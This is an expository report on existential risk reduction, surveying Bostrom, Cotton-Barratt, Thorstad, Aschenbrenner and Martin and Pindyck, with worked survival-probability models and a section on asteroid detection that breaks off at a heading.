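# Reducing, Removing or Avoiding an Existential Risk

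## What it means to reduce, remove or avoid a risk

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He lists four ways this could happen: humanity could die out early, survive but never reach technological maturity, reach it in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it and later ruin its prospects. He reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and added that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

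People reduce an existential risk when they make it smaller, as astronomers do by searching for asteroids on a collision course. They remove a risk when they get rid of it, as vaccination campaigns did with smallpox in nature. They avoid a risk when they decline to create it. The difference affects how much the effort was worth, because a risk that people have only reduced can still cause an existential catastrophe later.

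*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, calls Bostrom's definition and its close relatives techno-utopian because they count the failure to realise a vast technological future as a catastrophe in itself. That objection has force against the wider parts of the definition, but much less against extinction, which most analysis of defences deals with.

### Hazard, exposure and what remains

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an asteroid, a pathogen or a warhead. The risk is the chance and size of that harm. *Hazard*, an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, covers human activities as well as natural processes, so both an experiment and an earthquake can be hazards. The entry excludes armed conflict, which falls under international humanitarian law. Writers on existential risk include it, and nuclear war is one of their central cases.

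How much risk a hazard poses depends on what it meets. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write the relation as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard. Exposure is where the hazard and the weakness meet. An earthquake endangers a city only if the city stands in an earthquake zone and its buildings would fall in a quake of that size. The multiplication is only schematic, since nobody has a unit for vulnerability, but reducing any factor does reduce the risk, and eliminating any factor eliminates it.

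UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) adds a society's capacity to cope as a further element. The same entry describes residual risk, which remains even when effective measures are in place, and for which governments must keep emergency services and recovery plans ready. Residual existential risk is the remaining chance of losing everything. The advice to governments is sound for floods but does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to send or receive help.

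These chances cannot be estimated from past frequencies, because humanity has never died out. Bostrom uses probability in the epistemic sense, meaning the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the present evidence. In this sense, even an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

Risk management textbooks sort responses to risk into four types. A company considering building a chemical plant can drop the plan (avoidance), install sprinklers and train the staff (reduction), buy insurance (transfer), or set money aside and live with the danger (acceptance). All four have drawbacks. For example, avoidance gives up whatever the plant would have earned, and reduction can cause harms of its own, such as water damage from the sprinklers.

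A risk cannot be transferred when the harm falls on everyone. Insurance moves a loss from the party that suffers it to one that can bear it, but extinction leaves no insurer to pay and no claimant to collect. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), see a use for insurance before the event, since a premium can make the people who run a risky activity pay the expected cost of accidents. This probably works badly for an accident that kills everyone, because an insurer who will never face the claim has no reason to charge for it.

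Accepting an existential risk also differs from accepting an ordinary one. A firm that risks its own money decides mostly for itself, whereas a laboratory or state that accepts an existential risk does so on behalf of everybody. Some acceptance is still unavoidable. Bostrom points out that humanity cannot reduce existential risk to zero, because a vacuum phase transition (a change in the state of empty space, spreading outward from some remote galaxy) could in principle reach us at any moment.

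That leaves reduction and avoidance. Existential risks are harder to reduce than other risks. Engineers usually make things safer by studying what went wrong. Bostrom calls this the reactive approach, in which people observe what happens, limit the damage, and then make changes so that it is less likely to happen again. This approach is useless if the first failure is final, so precautions have to be good enough the first time, against a harm that nobody has observed. Bostrom doubts that many institutions can work like this, and he warns that imperfect attempts can backfire. Governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or an oppressive security apparatus, which could increase existential risk.

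### Why safety engineers put elimination first

Workplace safety has an older and more practical version of the same choice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish a ranking of protective measures, and CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives the order:

1. elimination of the hazard
2. substitution of something safer
3. engineering controls, which isolate people from the hazard
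4. administrative controls, which change how people work
5. personal protective equipment

An employer whose workers use a toxic solvent would first try to do without it, then look for a milder one, then put it under a fume hood, then limit the hours anyone spends near it, and finally hand out gloves. Elimination comes first because then "no exposure can occur", a phrase that Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* quotes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a CDC research institute. The first three measures also need little human cooperation, while gloves work only if workers remember to wear them.

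The ranking is only a preference. NIOSH grants that some hazards, such as shift work, are difficult or even impossible to eliminate, and that employers must manage these with lower-ranked measures. According to an archived *Hierarchy of Controls* page from 2016, elimination tends to be hardest in a process that is already running, and may be inexpensive and simple while the process is still being designed. Strictly speaking, an employer who designs out the solvent before the plant opens has avoided a hazard rather than eliminated one. The analogy is limited, because a plant designer can often make the same product another way, while a whole technology may have no substitute.

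Writers on existential risk often use "mitigation" for all three of these. Bostrom applies it to asteroid defence and building up reserves, and his discussion of barriers to mitigation also covers giving up dangerous research. UNDRR's *Mitigation* limits the word to lessening the impacts of a hazardous event, but notes that climate policy uses it for cutting emissions at the source. To keep cases comparable, this report uses mitigation to mean any measure that lowers the probability or the harm of a catastrophe but leaves the hazard in existence. Elimination means removing a hazard that already exists. Avoidance means not creating a hazard, or not doing the act that would expose people to it. An embankment therefore counts as mitigation, because the river remains and the embankment can fail, although UNDRR's *Prevention* lists embankments among the measures that eliminate flood risk.

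### Three layers of defence

Most disasters, even terrible ones, pose essentially no threat of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain this with three layers of defence that an event would have to get through. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. Suppose terrorists want to release an engineered virus. Police work that keeps the virus out of their hands is prevention, quarantine after the first cases is response, and the isolated communities and submarine crews whom the virus never reaches are part of humanity's resilience. The boundaries are blurry, as the researchers say. Their "response" includes preparations made in advance that others would call mitigation.

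For a given risk over a given period, say to 2100, they write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

where

- c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe;
- g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started;
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

Because g and e are each conditional on the previous stage, the multiplication does not require the layers to be independent. It holds for any danger that must pass through all three stages, but it covers only extinction. To cover the rest of Bostrom's definition, e would have to include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their potential.

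With invented figures of c = 10%, g = 50% and e = 2%, the product is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. The table shows how strengthening one layer changes p.

| Change | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Halve c | 5% | 50% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Halve g | 10% | 25% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Halve e | 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Cut c by one percentage point | 9% | 50% | 2% | 0.09% |
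| Cut g by one percentage point | 10% | 49% | 2% | 0.098% |

Halving any factor halves p, but equal cuts in percentage points have very different effects. Taking one point off e halves the risk of extinction, while taking one point off g barely changes it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative changes and ask which factor they can halve the most times with their money. A factor near 100% is usually a poor candidate, since reducing it to 50% may be much harder than halving a small one. In their example, a large asteroid strike is almost certain to cause global damage, so g is close to 1 and very hard to lower. They advise spending on deflection and secure food supplies instead.

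If every layer has a decent chance of stopping the danger, the paper recommends funding all three, because each layer has diminishing returns. The first money spent on a layer buys the easy improvements, and eventually more money would do as much good in another layer. This argument assumes a large budget, since a small one may run out while the best layer still offers the highest return.

The analysis also ignores interactions between layers, as its authors acknowledge. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic strengthen response but might slow research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable. The product still holds in such a case, but we can't assume that lowering one factor leaves the others unchanged.

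### When only abstention is left

Suppose g and e are both close to 1 and nobody can lower them. Then p roughly equals c, and prevention is the only layer that can reduce p. With c at 10%, the probability of extinction is about 10%, a hundred times the figure in the first row of the table, although the catastrophe is no more likely to start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. It is an inference from their formula that extends their point about asteroids to a danger against which resilience also fails.

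Their classification of dangers suggests where to look for such cases. The factor g is high when the damage is worldwide before anyone can react, spreads too fast, stays hidden for long, or stops people from cooperating. The factor e is high when the harm reaches every place where people could live, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere, or when an intelligent adversary, human or machine, sets out to find the survivors. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They spend most of their chapter calling for more attention to vulnerability and exposure, but they exempt a small class of hazards, such as a high-energy physics experiment that goes wrong. These hazards are so enormous that those two factors hardly matter and people can only manage the hazard "head-on".

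Managing a hazard head-on need not mean abstaining from anything. For an approaching asteroid it means deflection. Abstention enters when the catastrophe would begin with something that people choose to do, and in that case c has two parts:

c = a × s

Here a is the probability that somebody performs the act, and s is the probability that the act, once performed, sets off the catastrophe. (The symbols are not in the published formula.) When g and e are near 1, p is about a × s. If nobody performs the act, a is zero, so p is also zero.

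Safety work on the act itself lowers s. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count fail-safe design and careful operating routines as prevention, alongside the option to "eschew an accident-prone technology altogether". So avoidance need not be the only response to a risk that begins with a voluntary act. If engineers could bring s from one in ten down to one in a billion, and know that they had, there might be a good case for going ahead. The condition needs a further premise, that nobody can make the act safe enough, or that nobody can find out whether it is safe enough without running the risk. Deciding what counts as safe enough involves a value judgement about what the act would bring and what it would put at stake.

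Abstention is the only appropriate measure if response cannot contain the catastrophe, resilience would not let humanity outlast it, it starts with a voluntary act, and no available safeguard makes that act acceptably safe. If any of these conditions is false, some measure short of abstention has a place, either alongside abstention or instead of it.

Because *a* is the probability that anyone acts, one laboratory's restraint may hardly change it if ten others carry on. Whether abstention can be enforced is a separate question from whether it is the right response. Abstention also requires that people have noticed the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "unseen risk" for cases in which a small group could trigger a catastrophe without knowing that it was possible, most plausibly with a new technology. For these they recommend regular horizon scanning, and organisations in which warnings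 reach the people who make the decisions.

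## What a reduction is worth while the danger continues

The formula p = c × g × e covers one danger over one period. If people lower a risk but the hazard remains, humanity faces the danger again in every later period. Suppose the total existential risk is 20% per century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of surviving ten. If people halve the risk to 10% and keep it there, the chance of surviving ten centuries rises to about 35%. That is a large gain, but the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is still only about 3 in 100,000. Any constant risk eventually brings the chance of survival towards zero, although a smaller risk takes longer to do so.

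It doesn't follow that only a risk of exactly zero will do. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every century. It never reaches zero, yet the chance of surviving indefinitely is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65%

because nearly all of the danger lies in the first few centuries. How fast the risk falls matters a great deal. If it starts at 20% and drops to a half, a third and then a quarter of that figure, it also approaches zero, but too slowly to save anyone in the long run.

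| Risk in successive centuries | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries | Survive indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, … | 11% | 2 in 10 billion | 0 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 35% | 3 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5%, … | 54% | 34% | 0 |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The exact condition is that the per-century risks, each below 100%, add up to a finite number. In the last row they add up to 40%, while in the third row the sum grows without limit. So mitigation alone can secure a long future if people keep improving it fast enough. Elimination and avoidance are easier to sustain in one respect, because they remove a hazard's risk from every later century at once, provided nobody brings the hazard back.

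"Indefinitely" is an idealisation, since nobody can reduce some risks, such as Bostrom's vacuum phase transition. But the risk that remains hardly matters in practice if it is small enough. A constant risk of one in a billion per century would give humanity about a 1% chance of extinction over the next billion years.

### Bostrom's case for very small reductions

Bostrom argues that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost anything else people could do. He assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a hundred years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. This is his conservative estimate, and he gets far larger ones by including space settlement and minds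 that run on computers.

He therefore proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and grants that there are other moral ends.

Multiplying 10⁻⁸ by 10¹⁶ assumes that averting a catastrophe today secures the whole billion years. If the danger returns every century, averting one catastrophe secures much less.

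### The Simple Model

The philosopher David Thorstad works out how much less in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts from a model by Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, and Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, credits Thomas Adamczewski as well. Thorstad calls it the Simple Model. It has three assumptions: every century of human existence has the same value v, the risk r is the same in every century, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the world is

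V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and that later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which together make v/r. The cut is therefore worth

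fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, where v is the value of one century of human life, and halving a risk of 2% adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both reductions are worth half of v, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth v.

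If the cut is measured in percentage points, the case for it is even weaker for people who think the risk is high, because a cut of x points is worth xv/r. Taking 0.1 points off the risk is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%. However, a high risk may be easier to reduce by a point.

Thorstad argues against what he calls the astronomical value thesis, that the best available options for reducing existential risk have astronomical value. One century of everybody's life is still a great deal, and he allows that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He also has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

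With Bostrom's population of a billion people living hundred-year lives, a century holds 10⁹ lives, so v = 10⁹ in this model. If the risk is 20% in every century, taking 10⁻⁸ off this century's risk is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2, or 50 lives. Bostrom's figure for the same cut and population is 100 million lives. The whole difference, a factor of two million, comes from different assumptions about later centuries.

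Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a related criticism. Bostrom's calculation applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the billion years, but people today mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps a few more. At a constant risk, humanity has even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries only if the risk per century is below about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6, but its formula gives 1.8.) Common estimates for this century are 15 to 20 per cent, around a hundred thousand times higher. A tiny change in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous change in per-century risk. The criticism fails if the danger is confined to this century, because Bostrom's multiplication is then correct.

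### Reductions that last

Some measures outlast the century in which people take them, and a treaty or an institution might hold for several hundred years. In the Simple Model, cutting the risk to zero for N centuries is worth Nv, which is still modest unless N is very large.

A permanent cut does better. If people lower the risk by a fraction f in this century and all later ones, the per-century risk becomes (1 − f)r, and the gain is

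f/(1 − f) × v/r

From a starting risk of 20%, this gives the following values.

| Permanent cut | Risk left per century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.56v (five-ninths of v) |
| 50% | 10% | 5v |
| 90% | 2% | 45v |
| 99% | 0.2% | 495v |
| 100% | 0 | no finite limit |

The returns increase as the risk approaches zero. Going from a 90% cut to a 99% cut removes only another 1.8 percentage points of risk per century, yet it is worth ten times as much as the first 90%. The value depends on how long humanity can expect to last, which depends on the remaining risk. This is the model's clearest argument for preferring removal to reduction. But the last row would require removing every existential risk for all time, and Thorstad knows of no proposed intervention that could do so.

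### If later centuries are worth more

The value of a century may also grow, as larger populations live longer and better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. If value grows linearly, the Nth century from now is worth Nv. If it grows quadratically, that century is worth N²v. Cubic growth could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then fv/r for linear growth, fv(2 − r)/r² for quadratic growth and fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ for cubic growth. A 10% cut is worth:

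| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises every figure, but far more in a safe world than in a dangerous one, because most of the extra value lies in centuries that a dangerous world is unlikely to reach. At a risk of 20% per century, even quadratic growth leaves a 10% cut worth less than five times the value of the present century. Thorstad doubts that growth would be cubic, because demographers project a shrinking population and expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference at such a high risk.

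If value grows exponentially, the model can make the expected value of the future infinite. The sum stays finite only if the growth factor per century is below 1/(1 − r). At a risk of 20%, that limit is 1.25, which means growth of roughly 0.2% a year. Thorstad replies that nobody should project such growth forever. Income per head growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and well-being does not rise in proportion to money.

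### A time of perils

The Simple Model keeps the risk constant, and many people who think the present risk is high reject that assumption. They believe that humanity is living through a time of perils, in which its technology has outgrown its ability to manage it, and that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Thorstad traces the phrase to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Let the dangerous period last N centuries at a risk r, and let the risk afterwards be r′. The safe future is then worth S = v(1 − r′)/r′, and a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

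fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first term is the extra value within the dangerous period and can never exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe future, multiplied by what that future is worth. With r at 20%, a 10% cut this century has these values:

| Risk per century afterwards | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
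| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The prose of the paper's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. Its formula and table both give 16.)

A reduction in risk therefore has a very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die within the year, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

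The formula also restores the intuition that a bigger danger deserves more effort, at least when the dangerous period is short. The second term is largest when r equals 1/N. With two dangerous centuries ahead, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. With fifty ahead, such a cut is worth most when the risk is only 2%.

Whether a short time of perils is likely is an empirical question, and Thorstad finds the usual arguments weak. People who think the present risk is high blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad answers that neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk so far and so soon. He also doubts that political unity would be enough. A world government would care about everyone, but some states already contain more than 15%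 of the world's people, and many contain at least 5%. Replacing a state with 5% of the world's people with a world government could make reducing existential risk at most about twenty times as important to the people in charge, which he thinks is orders of magnitude too little.

Others hope space settlement will protect humanity. Colonies would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the combined risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. Colonies on Mars would help much less against an engineered pandemic or a hostile machine that could follow people there.

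Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage its risks. In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he restricts his claim to arguments that do not appeal to AI.

His objections show only that nobody has established the hypothesis. It could still be true, and even a modest probability that it is may be enough to give a reduction a high expected value. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and a 10% chance of two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. A 10% cut is then worth 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 160v, or about 16v, nearly all of it from the hypothesis you think unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point by citing Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would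 be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

A constant risk may not have to be high, according to the same reply. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, or about 10% per century, which Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, thought too high by a factor of at least ten. If the constant risk were a tenth as high, a given relative cut this century would still be worth fv, but a cut of a given number of percentage points would be worth ten times as much.

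### Whether wealth can buy the risk down

Thorstad's candidate for one of the best arguments for a time of perils comes from economics. Some economists think that pollution follows an environmental Kuznets curve, rising while a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. Rich people gain less from a little more consumption, and they have more to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) applies this idea to existential risk. In his model, as Thorstad presents it, one part of the economy produces consumption goods C and another produces safety H, and the risk at any moment is

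δ = constant × Cᵉ × H⁻ᵇ

The exponents e and b set how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety lowers it. A society that allocates its labour and research optimally spends little on safety while it is poor and shifts more of its effort to safety as it gets richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and also finds it in an earlier model by Charles Jones. If consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it, the risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero. The last row of the survival table shows this case, in which humanity has a real chance of lasting indefinitely even though nobody ever removes the danger completely.

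Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

In a later version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that faster technological development usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk for a while. Faster development makes society more willing to pay for safety and shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage of development carries a 10% risk per century, a society has a 35% chance of surviving it if it takes ten centuries to pass through, and a 59% chance if it takes five.

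This argument fails if the danger comes from the advance itself. If each new invention carries a one-off risk, inventing faster only brings the same risks closer together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this exception in a December 2024 version of their paper, as well as a second exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures.

Their reasoning mostly doesn't count against avoidance. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), the argument applies only if some risky technology already exists, because otherwise stagnation would be perfectly safe. The 2024 argument is also about accelerating all technology together. A society could decline to develop one especially hazardous technology and still grow rich enough to manage the hazards it already has.

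Thorstad doubts the 2020 model partly because it makes consumption the source of danger, whereas people who fear engineered pandemics or AI blame technology. Later versions of the model partly address this by treating technological development as a source of risk. He also doubts that moving workers into safety work will always help, since protecting against some dangers requires new technology, which can also be dangerous.

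His last objection is harder to answer. The model describes what society would do if it allocated its resources optimally, but safety from extinction is a global public good. Each country pays for its own precautions in full but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Wealth may make people willing to pay for safety without helping them agree on who should pay.

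### Several dangers at once

The r in these models covers every danger together, but people usually work on one at a time. If humanity faces two independent risks, one of 50% and one of 10%, it survives both with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, so the total risk is 55%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total to 50%, a gain of five percentage points rather than ten, because half of the time the larger danger would have destroyed humanity anyway. Removing the larger risk first would gain 45 points, and removing the smaller one after that would gain the full ten.

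In general, removing a risk raises the overall chance of survival by that risk's probability multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else. The philosopher Adam Elga, discussing the two-risk case on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the effect of the other risk is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each, but grows when one risk is large. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small absolute cut in the first adds about 24% more to overall survival than the same cut in the second.

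Over many centuries the other dangers matter much more. Suppose that in the Simple Model one hazard contributes b to the per-century risk and everything else contributes n, so that r = b + n. Suppressing the hazard for this century alone is worth vb/r. Removing it permanently is worth

v(1 − n)/n − v(1 − r)/r = vb/(nr)

which is 1/n times as much. If the remaining risk is 10% per century, permanent removal is worth ten times as much as a century of perfect suppression. If the remaining risk is 1%, it is worth a hundred times as much. So the advantage of eliminating a hazard, or of never creating it, depends heavily on how well people manage the others.

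Thorstad shows how much this can change a practical estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had assessed a hypothetical biosecurity programme that costs $250 billion and cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. They assumed a population of ten billion lasting a million years and left out other existential risks. In one of their three models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved, far below the tens of thousands of dollars that many governments would pay.

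When Thorstad assumed a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost per year of life rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost is $18 to $50, or $1,800 to $5,000 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. For comparison, he puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. These results depend on his assumption that total risk stays constant, which a believer in the time of perils would reject.

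### Why society might not avert every catastrophe

In all of these models, lowering one extinction risk makes it more worthwhile to lower the others, but the opposite can happen once people have to pay for their defences. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies disasters that permanently reduce people's consumption and can happen more than once. It measures the benefit of averting a disaster as w, the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to be rid of it, and the cost as τ, the share that society would have to give up. If there is only one disaster to consider, society should avert it when w is greater than τ.

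That rule can fail when there are two disasters. In their simplest example, each disaster is certain to halve future consumption, and averting either one costs 35% of consumption now and in the future. Society would give up 40% to avert one while the other remains, so averting either one alone is worthwhile. But it would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%. Welfare (higher is better) is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. The best choice is to avert one and live with the other, because paying for the first defence leaves people poorer and makes giving up the second 35% hurt more.

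Martin and Pindyck prove a general rule, which they summarise as "benefits add, costs multiply". They first restate benefits and costs in terms of utility:

B = (1 − w)¹⁻ᵑ − 1 and K = (1 − τ)¹⁻ᵑ − 1

Here η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer, and the formulas apply when η is greater than 1. Society should choose the set of disasters to avert that maximises

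(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of all the (1 + K)s)

If averting disaster 1 is already planned, averting disaster 2 as well is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. The required ratio therefore rises with the benefit of averting disaster 1.

Choosing projects in order from best to worst can therefore give the wrong answer. In one example with three disasters, averting the first is best if society can avert only one. Averting all three is better than that, but averting only the second and third is best of all. When η equals 1, these complications disappear, and society should avert every disaster for which w exceeds τ. When η is high enough, it should avert exactly one.

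Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to rough estimates for seven kinds of disaster: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost, but with η = 2 society should not avert climate change or earthquakes. With η = 4 it should avert climate change, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative, and the fact that the results change so much with η is a good reason not to read them as policy advice.

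None of this transfers directly to extinction. In their model, other disasters make averting a given one more valuable, because the survivors would be poorer and would miss each lost unit of consumption more. Thorstad's model gives the opposite result, because the other dangers may leave no survivors. Their model also excludes disasters that are too likely to destroy nearly all consumption, since these would make expected welfare infinitely bad. Resources are still limited when the risk is extinction, so spending on one defence can make another harder to afford.

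Martin and Pindyck also consider partial measures, which make a disaster less frequent without eliminating it. Society would give up more than half as much consumption to halve a disaster's frequency as to eliminate it. For example, if η is 2 and society would give up 50% of consumption to eliminate a disaster, it would give up a third of consumption to halve the frequency.

Whether society should reduce a risk without eliminating it depends on how the cost rises with the size of the reduction. If two successive cuts in frequency cost the same as one cut of the same total size, then, except by coincidence, society should partly reduce at most one kind of disaster and either eliminate each of the others or leave it alone. If the first cuts cost almost nothing and the last are prohibitively expensive, society should reduce every kind of disaster and eliminate none.

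## Asteroids and supereruptions, which nobody can abstain from

Asteroids would cross the Earth's orbit, and magma would collect under volcanoes, whatever people chose to do. Avoidance does not apply to these hazards, because in the formula c = a × s, *a* is the probability that somebody performs a dangerous act, and no such act causes them. They cannot be eliminated either, because nobody can clear the inner solar system of rock or empty every magma chamber. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such dangers natural risks, and point out that people generally have to detect and understand them before they can prevent them. Detection and understanding have advanced well for asteroids and much less well for volcanoes.

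### How a search lowers the risk

Craters and counts of nearby asteroids show roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the average chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 6,000 per century. Astronomers had already found about 95% of these asteroids and calculated that none would hit in the next hundred years. The remaining risk came from the other 5%, so it was 5% of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000. For asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, the most likely to cause extinction, the search cut the estimate from 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million.

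The search lowered the risk in the epistemic sense that Bostrom uses. It changed what people knew about the asteroids but not their paths, which already determined whether each one would hit.

A search also has a small chance of finding an asteroid on a collision course, which would push the estimated risk of an impact close to 100%. On average, a search leaves the estimate unchanged, because the small chance of this increase exactly balances the more likely decrease. Searching saves lives only if people can act on a bad result by deflecting the asteroid, evacuating the area or storing food.

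Astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit by finding the ellipse that best fits all their observations. With more observations, they can predict its path decades ahead, according to NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch*. In March 2021, radar measurements of the asteroid Apophis cut the uncertainty in its position at its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). The measurements also ruled out a collision in 2068. The estimated risk of a collision often rises before it falls, because the range of possible paths shrinks while the Earth is still inside it. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, the estimate reached about 3% in February 2025 and then dropped almost to zero within days.

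NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives these figures, from which the shares follow:

| Diameter | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported a rounder figure from Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer: about 40% of some 25,000 objects over 140 metres.

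Asteroids of 140 metres can devastate a region but would not threaten humanity's survival. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of them by 2020, a deadline it missed by a wide margin. NASA's main response is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect asteroids that are dark or appear close to the Sun. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives its five-year goal as finding two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids of this size. Reaching the 90% target should take 10 to 12 years of operation, according to the NASA inspector general's 2025 audit, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*. By then, funding constraints had raised the telescope's cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028.

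The search for asteroids had most of its effect on existential risk early, when astronomers found the biggest asteroids. The remaining work mainly protects cities and regions. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception because they can arrive with a year's warning or less, and no survey can list them decades in advance.

### Pushing an asteroid aside

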